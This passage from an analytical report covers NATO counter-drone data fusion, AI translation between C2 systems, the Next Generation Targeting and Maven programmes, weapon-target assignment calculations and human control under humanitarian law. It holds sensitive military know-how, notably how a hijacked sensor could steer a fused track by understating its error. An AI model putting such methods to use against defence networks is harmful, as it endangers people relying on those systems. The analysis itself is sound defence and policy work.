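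The evidence for connection is better under ordinary conditions. LMT reported that the 2025 trial used 5G and satellite links to combine data from several countries' systems into a common operating picture. The closing scenario involved stopping a drone and then disposing of its explosives. Organisers also told Resilience Media that soldiers had brought down a drone with a single shot, which is encouraging but weak evidence about the network. Warren Low, who directs DiBaX, spoke of "many instances where problems had occurred" and praised how the teams had solved them together. Other countries would benefit more from a list of those problems than from another successful demonstration.

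The Latvian Ministry of Defence announced a stronger focus for 2026 on connecting sensors and effectors, especially sensors that can detect and identify new threats. The programme included network trials in the field and combined scenarios with uncrewed systems and decision-support software. Shephard reported that a main feature of the DiBaX part of FUSE was joining different countries' C2 systems into one picture. The trial had thus moved from carrying data between countries towards making that data usable in different C2 software.

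In November, NATO published its first alliance-wide strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications. NATO (2026) presents these networks as a way to fuse counter-drone and sensor technologies. The networks are necessary for that, but the systems they connect must also be able to read each other's messages.

### Agreeing on a common language

The established solution is for countries to adopt a common standard. NATO's standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, commit the countries that ratify them to the same procedures or technical formats. NATO also issues standardisation recommendations, or STANRECs, which are voluntary.

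A common format reduces the number of interfaces needed. NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) reports that 40 companies brought more than 60 counter-drone systems and 40 C2 applications to a technical test in the Netherlands in May 2026. Connecting each of 60 systems to each of 40 applications separately would take 2,400 interfaces, but if they all used one format, 100 would be enough, one for each product. NCIA also assessed how stable the tracks were and how well the systems identified drones, since a connection is only useful if its data is good.

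The common format for counter-drone equipment is SAPIENT, which the British Ministry of Defence developed. The published standard sets out the structure, format and content of the messages, according to BSI, the British standards body. Each sensor analyses its own raw data and sends only a short summary, such as a track and a classification, according to the UK government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. Fusion software combines the summaries and can direct sensors and effectors in response. Sending only summaries saves network capacity and lets a manufacturer keep its methods secret, but the fusion software cannot go back to the original sound or radar echo if two summaries disagree.

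Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, offers a free tool that checks whether a product's messages follow the standard. One of the main advantages of an agreed format is that every company can test against the same published rules before it arrives at the range. But a correctly formatted message can still be false. The standard defines what information products exchange, not how they work inside, so two sensors may both report 90% confidence when one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%.

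SAPIENT also shows how long standards take to adopt. Airforce Technology reported that it linked 17 sensor modules to seven decision-making modules in NATO's 2021 trial. Five years later, the company Airwayz announced that NCIA had certified its C2 platform under STANREC 4869 to connect with 31 fusion nodes and 15 sensors or effectors at the network's edge, according to Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026). The UK guidance still describes NATO's adoption as under way, but certificates issued under STANREC 4869 suggest that the recommendation is already in use. Defence Online (2026) argues that buyers are making the voluntary standard a requirement in practice, because products without it are becoming harder to sell.

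In NTSA's *NATO Needs to Speak One Data Language* (2025), a speaker named Cushman complained that soldiers may first see a new standard after five or six years, when it is out of date and incompatible with their existing systems. Drones, by comparison, change within months. Standards take this long because countries have to agree on what each data field means and pay to change equipment that already works. At its TIDE Sprint meetings, NATO Allied Command Transformation brings together operators, engineers and officials to turn ideas into specifications, profiles and measurable criteria. A profile narrows the options in a standard, because two products can follow the same standard and still fail to connect if they use different options.

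Even with standards, connecting national networks takes a lot of work. NCIA reported that nearly 250 of its specialists supported Steadfast Cobalt, a 2026 exercise in which the participants joined a shared mission network. The specialists coordinated the design of the services and set up the interoperability tests.

### AI as a translator

At FUSE, NATO explored using AI to make different C2 systems work together. Shephard described this as a possible way around the slow standards committees, and Cazalet also listed it among the methods on display. Two countries could keep their own systems and use software to convert messages between them, without waiting for 32 governments to agree.

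AI could translate between two systems' message formats in two ways, each with a different weakness. A language model could translate every message as it arrives, working out from context that "ALT" in one system means "height" in the other. Or a model could study both formats once and write an ordinary converter, which engineers would test before anyone relied on it.

| | Agreed standard | AI translates each message | AI writes a converter |
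|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of setting up | Years to agree, then quick for each new product | Fast, even for an unfamiliar format | Fast, plus time for testing |
| Speed in use | Very fast | Slower, and the delay may vary | Very fast |
| Typical error | Countries interpret a field differently | Occasional errors that are hard to predict | The same error in every affected message |
| Checking | Published rules and shared test tools | Constant monitoring | Thorough testing before use and after each update |

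If a model translating live messages gets 99.9% of fields right, each message has 20 fields, and errors are independent, about 2% of messages contain at least one error. Ten tracks that each update every two seconds produce 18,000 messages an hour, so roughly 360 would be faulty. Many of the errors would be harmless or corrected by the next update, but nobody could predict which ones. A converter makes the same mistake every time, which is worse if nobody notices, but engineers can find the mistake with a test message and fix it permanently.

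The most obvious mistakes are usually the least dangerous, because operators notice them. If software swaps latitude and longitude, a drone over Riga appears on the coast of Oman. If it reads a height of 500 feet as 500 metres, the drone appears at a plausible height, but an interceptor searches for it almost 350 metres too high. Time zones can also cause errors, because Poland is an hour behind Lithuania. A Polish track stamped with local time could look an hour old in Vilnius, and the Lithuanian software might discard it.

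An error in the identity field could kill someone. Suppose one country's system distinguishes between "suspect" and "hostile", while its neighbour's has no "suspect" category. If the translation software labels suspects "hostile", a light aircraft with a broken transponder appears on the neighbour's screen as a confirmed enemy. If it labels them "unknown", a real attack may get too little attention. Neither label is correct, so the two governments have to decide what the software should do, which requires the same kind of negotiation that slows down standards committees.

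Engineers can catch some errors by translating a message into the other format and back. This test reveals lost information but doesn't catch confusion between feet and metres. If the software copies the number 500 in both directions without converting it, the original message comes back intact. Comparing translated tracks with the receiving country's own radar is a better check, at least where both countries can detect the same aircraft. For the most important fields, such as identity, height and time, software should also show the original value and not fill in a guess if that value is unclear.

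AI is therefore most useful alongside standards. Translating directly between 40 C2 applications would involve 780 pairs, each needing its own tests. If AI instead wrote converters from older national systems into one agreed format, there would be 40 to test. This would lose some of the speed that attracted NATO to the idea, because the format has to be agreed first, but counter-drone equipment already has one.

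### The first cross-border test

In May 2026, Gent told Rozouvan that he wanted to hold NATO's first cross-border sensor-to-shooter test by the end of the year. In such a test, data from a sensor in one country guides a weapon in another. At least two members from central and eastern Europe would take part, passing targeting data through the EFDI's digital backbone. The backbone was still "in design and development", and programmers from several countries had been working on it with companies for three months. Gent confirmed that they were also integrating large language models.

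It is not clear whether the test has taken place. FUSE covered part of the same task by showing several countries' data on one screen in Latvia, but that is different from acting on a track from across the border. The 2025 flights between Estonia and Latvia crossed a border but involved no weapon. Earlier in 2026, during the exercise Crystal Arrow, soldiers at Sēlija integrated sensors and effectors within one country, which is a natural step before trying it with two.

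Reports from December describe the links as work in progress. At LANDEURO, an army conference, Major General Christopher Norrie called for "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). A kill web is a network in which many sensors can pass targets to many weapons, so it still works if one is lost. US commanders said the data backbone could let allies share data freely while keeping control of their own operations (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*).

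The EU is working on a similar problem. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* that a project led by the French company Thales moved forward after a live test by eight countries. Several European projects for sharing tactical data now exist. Competition may produce better software, but a country that belongs to two of these projects will need another translator if they do not agree on how to connect to each other.

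Pisoni, the director of LCI-X, told NCIA that "technical interoperability is only the starting point." The organisers of a useful cross-border test would publish the time at each stage, from the first detection in one country to the decision in the other, and how far the track was from the drone's true position when the track arrived. The test should also include a broken link, a second drone and a friendly aircraft.

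### Is sharing the main shortage?

The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) argues that NATO members already collect a great deal of information on the alliance's eastern flank but do too little to combine it, so sensing capacity is not the core challenge there. The argument is attractive because a software link can make an existing radar useful to several countries, while a new radar takes years to buy and needs a crew.

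The incidents since 2025 only partly support this for low-flying drones. Polish tracking data could have given Lithuania earlier warning of the 18 October drone, but Latvia had no ally across the border to warn it of the 7 May drones. NATO probably has enough sensors for large aircraft at high altitude but too few for small drones near the ground. Better data sharing would show more clearly where gaps remain.

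*Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025), from the HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, lists institutional, organisational and cultural obstacles to governments sharing data, as well as technical ones. Mivy James, chief technology officer at the British Ministry of Defence, said after watching DiBaX that the secure sharing of sovereign data was "one of the biggest technical challenges that we still face", according to Resilience Media. Countries want to share information while controlling who has access to it.

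Security classification is difficult because even a simple track can reveal a secret. A drone's position is hardly sensitive, since its operator knows it too. But if a country's tracks regularly begin 40 kilometres from a certain hill, anyone who reads them can work out where the radar is and how far it reaches. A country can reduce this risk by delaying the tracks, rounding off the positions or leaving out which sensor made them. Each makes the tracks harder to fuse, because fusion needs recent positions, known errors and a label for the source.

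National caveats can apply to data as well as to troops. Suppose Latvia combines readings from three countries, one of which does not allow its data to go to civilian authorities. The combined track then falls under the same restriction, so the Latvians may not be able to show it to the airport or the police, even though the other two countries would agree. One solution is to store each reading with its restrictions and calculate a second track without the restricted one. In the earlier two-sensor example, losing the better reading would raise the error from 45 metres to 100, which would be too coarse to guide an interceptor but accurate enough for deciding whether to close an airport.

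Connections also give attackers more ways in. Encryption and digital signatures stop outsiders from inserting false messages, but they don't help if someone takes control of a genuine sensor, because the attacker can then exploit the weighting formula. Suppose a hijacked sensor reports an error of only five metres, while an uncompromised one reports an error of 50 metres. The software gives the false reading 99% of the weight. If that reading is 100 metres from the true position, it is close enough to be matched to the same drone, and it pulls the combined position 99 metres off. By repeating this in small steps, an attacker could lead the track away from the real drone.

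Engineers can limit the effect of a false reading by capping the weight of any single sensor. With a cap of 50%, the same false reading would move the estimated position by only 50 metres. But the cap would also make the estimate less accurate when the sensors are working normally. The sensors with errors of 100 and 50 metres would each get half the weight, and the combined error would rise from 45 metres to 56.

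## How is AI meant to speed up targeting?

Even with a perfect shared display, a commander has to decide which objects on it to attack, in what order and with what. In NATO headquarters this takes many people and a lot of time. Hart (2025) recalls in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that the alliance struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day during the 2011 air campaign in Libya. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, worked on the campaign with NATO officers, one of whom was frustrated with the alliance's "Post-it note" methods. He attributes the difficulty partly to a lack of aircraft, but also to too few trained targeting staff, slow data systems and disagreements between allies over law and policy.

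Hart expects a war against an equally strong opponent to involve hundreds of targets a day. He estimates that full digitisation could raise capacity more than tenfold. That estimate deserves more caution than his account of Libya, because he now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends.

### Six phases for one depot

Joint targeting, in which land, sea, air and other forces work together, has six phases in NATO doctrine. Suppose NATO is at war and the enemy supplies its drone units from an ammunition depot 200 kilometres behind the front.

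The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves broad sets of targets, such as ammunition supply. In phase 1, the commander's planners turn this guidance into a targeting annex to the operation plan, covering which effects the commander wants, who may approve which targets and how staff will measure success. NATO requires the intended outcomes to be observable and measurable, so planners could write "halve the number of drones reaching our ports within two weeks" but not "weaken the enemy".

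Analysts find the depot in phase 2, target development. They study the enemy's supply system from the factory to the front line and look for the parts whose loss would damage it most. For each candidate they build a file on its identity, location, function and significance, comparing satellite images with intercepted signals and other reports. Legal advisers help them choose lawful targets. If a Target Validation Board then finds the depot valid, it puts the depot on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if attacks are allowed only under certain conditions, such as at night. Hospitals and other protected places go on a no-strike list.

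In phase 3, specialists work out how to act against the depot. They measure its exact coordinates, choose the point of impact and calculate which weapon would do enough damage, a task known as weaponeering. They also estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Jamming the depot's radios or attacking its computers might be enough, so a bomb is not always the best option. The phase ends with a draft list of priorities.

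In phase 4, the commander approves or cancels entries on that list and assigns the approved targets to the air, land or naval command. In phase 5, those commands plan the missions and issue orders, while staff watch for changes that would require moving resources elsewhere.

In phase 6, assessment, analysts check whether the depot's buildings are damaged, whether it can still supply ammunition and whether fewer drones now reach the ports. The answers can differ, because the enemy may have moved the ammunition out the day before. Analysts also track civilian casualties, and their findings shape the next round of planning.

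Staff can plan an attack on a depot days ahead, which NATO calls deliberate targeting. A drone launcher on a lorry requires dynamic targeting, which means staff must do the same work during current operations, usually within 24 hours. NATO's targeting doctrine does not cover close combat or limit self-defence, so a crew under attack by a drone does not need a validation board's approval to defend itself. A faster targeting cycle therefore matters most for targets such as the launcher and the depot.

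Much of the manual work in these phases is moving information around. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), published by the London defence research institute RUSI, describes the older way of working, in which large staffs collected, transferred and updated data across separate systems. Staff also have to talk to each other, for example to agree whether to jam an enemy radar from an aircraft or provoke it into transmitting and then destroy it.

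### What NGT would take over

ACT's Next Generation Targeting project (NGT) has four main functions: merging data, ranking candidate targets, matching effectors to them and presenting options to commanders. ACT does not assign these functions to phases, so their placement in the table is an inference.

| Phase | What the staff produce | What NGT might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims and guidance | Targeting annex to the operation plan | Turning the commander's intent, rules of engagement and legal limits into inputs for software |
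| 2. Target development | Lists of valid, restricted and protected targets | Merging data and ranking candidates |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Draft list of priorities | Matching effectors to targets |
| 4. Commander's decision | Approved list of priorities | Presenting options |
| 5. Planning and execution | Orders | Keeping the shared picture up to date |
| 6. Assessment | Report on the effects achieved | No specific function described |

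Merging helps most when several countries each hold part of the evidence. One ally may have a satellite image of lorries outside the depot, another an intercepted radio message and a third a report of a train arriving at night. Today an analyst has to know that all three exist, request them and notice that they concern the same place. NGT is "federated", meaning that countries keep their own systems and connect them using the data links and formats described in the previous section. The software would still have to identify one country's "Depot 14" and another's "northern store" as the same place.

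A simple way to rank targets would be to multiply each target's importance by the chance that it is still where analysts last saw it. The depot, with an importance of 8 and a 95% chance of still being there, would score 7.6. A launcher with an importance of 10, last seen two hours ago, might have only a 50% chance and score 5. If a drone then spots the launcher again and the chance rises to 90%, the launcher's score becomes 9 and it moves ahead of the depot. Software can repeat this calculation for thousands of targets whenever a report arrives, which no staff could do by hand. ACT has not described how NGT would score targets, and a real system would need more than two factors.

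ACT aims to reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priorities. The value of the shorter list depends on which targets the software keeps. Suppose experienced analysts with unlimited time would choose a particular set of 1,000. A random selection would contain about 100 of them. If the software's list contained 900, it would save a great deal of work but still leave out 100 targets that the analysts considered important. Even the shorter list would take NATO 33 to 50 days to work through at the pace of its Libyan campaign.

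NATO Allied Command Transformation plans a "human control interface" that filters out what it calls the noise of the battlefield for the commander. The commander might see two options for the depot, such as a missile strike tonight or an attack on the railway bridge that supplies it, each with its likely effect and the reports behind it. The filter saves time only if the staff trust it enough not to go back through the raw reports to check what it left out.

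ACT also wants NGT to automatically account for the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds. Some rules are easy to express in software, such as a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a listed hospital. A commander's intent is harder to express because it usually contains judgements such as "avoid provoking a wider war", and two officers may disagree on what that rules out.

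In May, NATO Allied Command Transformation compared NGT's role on the battlefield to that of air traffic control in crowded skies. The comparison fits the volume of data, but targeting is harder because an enemy hides and sends false signals, whereas airliners report their own positions. Tollast and colleagues point out that equipment for locating radio transmitters becomes less accurate at long range, and that decoy transmitters can fool it. Unless the target is in a remote, empty area, staff will usually need an image as well.

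### NGT, ARTEMIS and Maven

NATO has two other targeting programmes that are easy to confuse with NGT. ARTEMIS (Advanced, Rapid, Targeting and Effects Mission Information System) is a planned system that the allies will fund jointly. It is meant to cover all six phases of the cycle, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The North Atlantic Council has approved its development strategy, and NATO has divided the work into four projects.

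One of the four projects is for the detailed work of phase 3. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advanced Target Development for Next NATO Joint Targeting Capability* (2026) asked companies, universities and member countries what they could offer for it. The command was looking for ways to measure a target's coordinates, analyse images, recommend weapons, estimate collateral damage and help judge the damage after a strike. Countries would share only the minimum information about their weapons and could keep some classified data to themselves. That would limit the software's recommendations, because it can't recommend a weapon well if the weapon's owner withholds its range or blast size.

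Responses were due on 27 March 2026. ACT said the request did not commit it to buying anything and asked for rough price estimates to plan the funding, so ARTEMIS was still being planned at that point. The phrase "next NATO joint targeting capability" sounds like NGT, but the request does not mention NGT.

Maven Smart System NATO, by contrast, is already in use. The American company Palantir makes it, and NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalised the contract on 25 March 2025, DefenseScoop reported. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements and was one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to *NATO to modernize warfighting capabilities with advanced AI-enabled system*, from the research institute IRIA. The choice of an American supplier is sensitive, since ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI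 without the United States.

The users belong to Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Maven combines data from many sources on one platform and applies language models and other AI to it for targeting, planning and following events. Tollast and colleagues describe such platforms as mainly aids to integration and workflow. For example, AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that if a country labels an image "not for targeting", Maven can keep it out of the targeting workflow so that nobody uses it there by mistake.

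NATO introduced Maven gradually. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), staff first used it in an exercise in May 2025, and a larger exercise later that year was to be its first real test. Vice Admiral James Morley, a deputy commander at NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, told Janes (2026) in March that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". His headquarters had not yet received it.

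Three months later, on 22 June, Maven reached "full technical operational capability", according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and could run on classified networks in exercises and real missions. This technical milestone means that the software works and that headquarters may use it, but does not show that they choose better targets or choose them faster.

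The three programmes could fit together. ACT wants NGT to connect systems that allies already have, which could include Maven, and some ACT experts also help develop Maven. Lessons from NGT trials could help ACT write the requirements for ARTEMIS. But ACT's descriptions of NGT don't mention Maven or ARTEMIS, and they don't suggest that NGT is a new version of Maven or part of ARTEMIS. Success with one programme is therefore weak evidence that the others will succeed.

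### How to halve the time

ACT wants NGT to cut the time between receiving information and making a decision by more than 50%. Its fact sheet says NGT "will" do this, but in May ACT called it a strategic goal, which is more accurate. ACT doesn't say how many minutes or hours the process takes now, so any example of the time saved has to be hypothetical.

Suppose that a headquarters needs 60 minutes to get from the first reports about a target to an order. Staff spend 20 minutes sorting the reports, 25 developing the target, 10 reviewing it and 5 issuing orders. If AI shortens the first two tasks by 70%, the times change as follows:

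| Task | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | 20 | 6 |
| Developing the target | 25 | 7.5 |
| Review | 10 | 10 |
| Issuing orders | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 28.5 |

The total falls by 52.5%, which narrowly meets the goal without shortening the review. If AI cut the time for sorting and target development by only half, the total would be 37.5 minutes. To reach 30, the headquarters would have to cut 7.5 of the 15 minutes that remain for review and orders. A commander trying to meet the goal might well take them from the review.

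Some planners want the checks themselves to save time. Britain is building a national counterpart to NGT, the Digital Targeting Web, and its team has adopted the principle that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that checks are extra steps, which by nature slow a process down. That is true of any single decision, but a good check can prevent a wasted strike and the work of repeating it. A better principle might be to save time on the clerical work and leave the review as long as it needs to be.

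Even with perfect software, sorting and target development will not always shrink by 70%, because some of that time is spent waiting. Suppose that 10 of the 25 minutes for developing the target are the time a drone needs to fly over and take a new picture. Software can then shorten only the other 15. If it cuts sorting and analysis by 70%, sorting takes 6 minutes, analysis 4.5, the drone flight 10, and review and orders 15, for a total of 35.5 minutes, a reduction of only 41%. In a large war the wait could be longer, because many headquarters would want the same few drones and satellites.

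Waiting for a meeting can matter even more. If a validation board meets once a day, a new target waits 12 hours on average. Saving 31.5 minutes would then shorten a 13-hour process by 4%. For such targets, holding more meetings or letting lower-ranking officers approve more of the list would save far more time than AI. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to make most of the decisions, whatever software they had. Ministers and generals who are used to following individual strikes would have to accept this.

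The result also depends on where the measurement ends. Strictly, information-to-decision latency ends with the decision, so the 5 minutes for issuing orders should not count. The time then falls from 55 minutes to 23.5, or by 57%. The percentage improvement is smaller if the measurement includes the missile's flight. With a 13-minute flight, the whole sequence falls from 73 minutes to about 42, or by 43%. The depot will still be there after either period, but a launcher on a lorry may not be. If it drives off 45 minutes after firing, the missile arrives in time under the faster process and too late under the slower one.

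Against depots, AI increases the number of targets a headquarters can process. Suppose a separate team handles each of the four tasks, so that several targets can be in progress at once. Without AI, the team that develops targets is the slowest, finishing one every 25 minutes, or 2.4 an hour. With AI, it needs 7.5 minutes per target. The 10-minute reviews are then the slowest step, so the headquarters can process six targets an hour, two and a half times as many. But the reviewers, who used to work for 10 minutes in every 25, no longer have a break between targets.

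### What the trials measured

No measured time savings are known from NGT's three trials in June, September and October 2026. In May, before the trials, ACT said they would help test how the project could support faster decisions. In the remarks Cazalet quotes, General Annibale described NGT's purpose to reporters at NATO FUSE but did not say how much time it had saved. Shephard reported on the attempt to join different C2 systems into one picture, which is a necessary step towards NGT's goal. A visitor can see whether the systems share a picture, but not how long a decision takes.

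A figure such as "52% faster" would mean little without the baseline and the scenario. The baseline is how long similar staff took over the same task without NGT. Almost any software would look good compared with an inexperienced team or an obsolete system. The scenario includes how many targets there were, how many of them moved and whether anyone jammed the network. A trial with 50 well-documented buildings is weak evidence of how the software would perform with 10,000 objects in a war.

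The last is the error rate. Suppose a staff handles 10 targets an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, or one mistake every ten hours. With new software, it handles 25 an hour and gets 2% wrong, so it works two and a half times as fast but makes a mistake every two hours. ACT would need to count both the targets the software wrongly recommended and the ones it missed, because a system could look accurate simply by recommending very few targets.

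Other recent events also provide little evidence about latency. Allison's report on the July rehearsal of finding and engaging targets under Eastern Sentry gives no times. Tollast and colleagues cite reports that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or about 75 an hour. But they attribute this to decades of collected data. Most of the work of choosing and describing those targets came before the first strike, so the number shows the value of preparation more than the speed of decisions.

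The same war is a reason to doubt that speed is enough. Tollast and his co-authors argue that neither the campaign against Iran nor Israel's war in Gaza, both fought with exceptionally fast targeting, could yet count as a strategic victory. They warn against goals defined as a number of targets in a given time, such as one European general's aim of identifying 3,000 a day. This criticism applies less to NGT's latency goal, because deciding faster is clearly useful when a launcher is about to leave. It applies more to NGT's list of 1,000 priorities, because attacking more targets is useful only if they are the right ones, which depends on the aims that people set in phase 1.

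### Which effector for which target?

Matching effectors to targets is a task in which software has a clear advantage, because the best choice for one target can spoil the choices for the others. Operations researchers call it the weapon–target assignment problem. In its standard form, the aim is to make the expected value of the surviving targets as small as possible:

*S* = Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ).

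Here *V*ⱼ is the value of target *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that effector *i* destroys it. *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the commander sends effector *i* against target *j* and 0 if not, and each effector can go to only one target. The product Πᵢ is the chance that the target survives everything sent against it, if the attempts are independent. The total *S* is the sum, over all targets (Σⱼ), of this chance multiplied by the target's value.

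Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. Effector 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying A and a 0.8 chance of destroying B. Effector 2 has a 0.8 chance against A but only 0.3 against B. The obvious approach is to make the best single match first. Assigning effector 1 to A destroys an expected value of 9 (0.9 × 10), more than any other pairing. That leaves effector 2 for B, which adds 2.4 (0.3 × 8), for a total of 11.4.

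Swapping them works better. Effector 1 removes 6.4 from B, effector 2 removes 8 from A, and the total is 14.4. Effector 1 does a little worse than before, but effector 2 does much better, because it is good against A and nearly useless against B. These are all the ways to use both effectors:

| Effector 1 attacks | Effector 2 attacks | Expected value removed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
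| A | B | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| B | A | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| A | A | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| B | B | 6.9 | 11.1 |

An officer can compare four plans on paper. With ten effectors and ten targets there are 10 billion (10¹⁰) plans, and for large cases software usually has to accept a good plan that may not be the best. ACT writes that NGT "optimizes an effector for every threat", but does not explain the method or specify whether NGT would choose for each target separately or for all of them together. In the example, choosing for all targets together removes 3 points (26%) more value with the same two weapons.

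### When the numbers are wrong

People or other software have to estimate the inputs to this calculation, and a wrong estimate can make the recommended plan worse than the simple approach. Suppose effector 2's chance against A is really 0.4, because the enemy has just started jamming it. The recommended plan then removes 10.4 (6.4 + 4), less than the 11.4 from the simple approach. The recommended plan is better only if that chance is above 0.5.

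Tests on a range may not settle that. If the estimate of 0.8 came from four hits in five attempts, the software would still display 14.4 to one decimal place, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true chance of a hit would run from about 28% to 99%. That interval includes values for which the recommendation is wrong, even if conditions in the war are the same as on the range.

Values are even harder to estimate, because they are judgements about what matters. Suppose that A is a railway bridge far behind the front, and B is a drone crew attacking a NATO brigade. The brigade may well value the crew at 8, while a higher headquarters trying to cut off the enemy's supplies may value it at only 2. The best plan is to attack both targets if the crew is worth 8, but to send both effectors against the bridge if it is worth 2, since that removes 9.8, compared with 9.6 for either way of dividing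 them. Tollast and colleagues describe a similar conflict in Ukraine, where some evidence suggests that hunting drone crews can divert surveillance from more important supply targets. Software can't resolve such a disagreement, and the disagreement will stay hidden if one person enters a value that nobody else sees.

An error in the shared picture can also make the calculation wrong. Suppose two allies report the same bridge under different names, and the software lists it as two targets worth 10 each. It will assign one effector to each entry and calculate an expected total of 17 (9 + 8). Both effectors are actually aimed at the same bridge, so the expected total is only 9.8, and the drone crew goes on working. Tollast and his co-authors warn that allies with poorly connected targeting systems could waste scarce weapons in this way.

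Many errors do no harm, however. In the original example, the recommended plan remains the best as long as B is worth more than 2.25, so it hardly matters whether the true value is 6 or 10. Next to each recommendation, the software could show how far an estimate would have to change before another plan became better. A commander who saw that the plan depends on effector 2 succeeding half of the time would know to ask the staff about that estimate. This would be more useful than a single score and would take little extra computing for a plan of this size.

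The formula counts only the value of targets. It leaves out the price of the effectors and the possibility that a commander will need them later, so it will assign a scarce missile for a tiny gain. Planners can correct this by subtracting a penalty for each effector used. The formula also leaves out harm to civilians, but subtracting a number for that harm would be a poor solution because a large enough military value could outweigh it. Staff have to remove protected places before the calculation starts and rule out weapons that would do too much damage nearby. If a school has been mistakenly listed as a headquarters worth 8, the software will calculate the most efficient way to destroy it.

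## What must a human still decide?

A reviewer could still stop the strike on the school in the last example, but only with enough time, information and authority. NATO has promised that people will keep this power. It also plans to have software apply some of the rules that its staff now apply.

### The promises and the plan

NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) says of NGT that "human judgment remains the ultimate authority". Nora Malchin, who leads the project, described it in May as "accelerating decision without replacing judgement". In the same announcement, ACT said NGT reflects NATO's emphasis on meaningful human control, which means a person understands a use of force and can really decide on it or stop it.

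Under EFDI, the plan for NATO's eastern border, human operators will have the final say on whether a drone can strike a target, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, product manager for the initiative's data backbone, said people would decide what the drones do but would not need to fly them, because "we don't have a million pilots".

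ACT also plans to feed the rules of engagement and legal thresholds into what its fact sheet calls "the automated targeting system". It expects this to reduce the burden on staff, and says NGT can shrink staff sizes and let the remaining people "track and validate more targets".

The plan is consistent with the promise, because software can check 10,000 candidates against a rule while a person still decides on each strike. But if fewer people validate more targets, they have less time for each one. ACT has not published how long it expects a person to spend on a target. "Ultimate authority" is also vague and could mean any of three very different jobs.

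### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person may have to approve each attack before it happens. The operator of a Blaze interceptor, for example, decides whether to set off the warhead.

If a human has only a veto, the weapon fires unless someone stops it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, but the crew can still switch it off.

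With some weapons, a person only sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and plays no part in individual attacks. For example, the Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and dives at enemy radars it detects there.

Whether an operator must approve each shot or can only veto it matters most when many targets arrive at once. Suppose ten drones arrive together and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. If the operator must approve every shot, the last decision comes after 200 seconds, when a drone flying at three kilometres a minute has covered ten kilometres. If the operator instead has 20 seconds to veto any of the shots, the defenders engage all ten drones after they have flown one kilometre, but the operator has only two seconds to judge each.

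| The person's role | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | No attack | Too slow against a swarm |
| Can veto an attack | The attack goes ahead | Silence counts as consent, even if nobody looked |
| Sets limits beforehand | The attack goes ahead within the limits | Nobody can react to a change, such as a rescue helicopter entering the area |

Setting limits can involve more judgement than approving each engagement. An officer may spend an hour deciding which airspace to close to civilian traffic, while an operator may have two seconds for each drone. Approval can also become a formality. In March 2003, an American Patriot system's software classified a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they shot the jet down, killing both men on board.

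EFDI's promise clearly describes approval, at least for strikes by drones. ACT's wording for NGT would fit all three roles.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law governs attacks in armed conflict. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that all NATO members except the United States and Turkey have ratified. The United States still accepts the treaty's basic rules on protecting civilians as binding.

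The rule of *distinction* limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or house is not in military use.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

*Precautions* are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

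Proportionality is much harder to build into software than a no-strike list. Suppose a strike on the ammunition depot from the previous section would probably kill three civilians. If the depot holds enough ammunition for a month of drone attacks, a commander might judge the strike proportionate. If the enemy emptied it last night, the strike brings no military advantage, and even one expected death is excessive. Software with a fixed limit of five expected civilian deaths would allow both strikes.

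A numerical threshold can still help determine who should make a decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. A threshold in NGT could likewise send difficult cases to a more senior officer, who would make the judgement.

These rules place duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but none expressly requires a person to approve every attack. It is hard to see how someone could verify a target without understanding why the software proposed it. But commanders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves, so the law does not require them to repeat all of the analysis.

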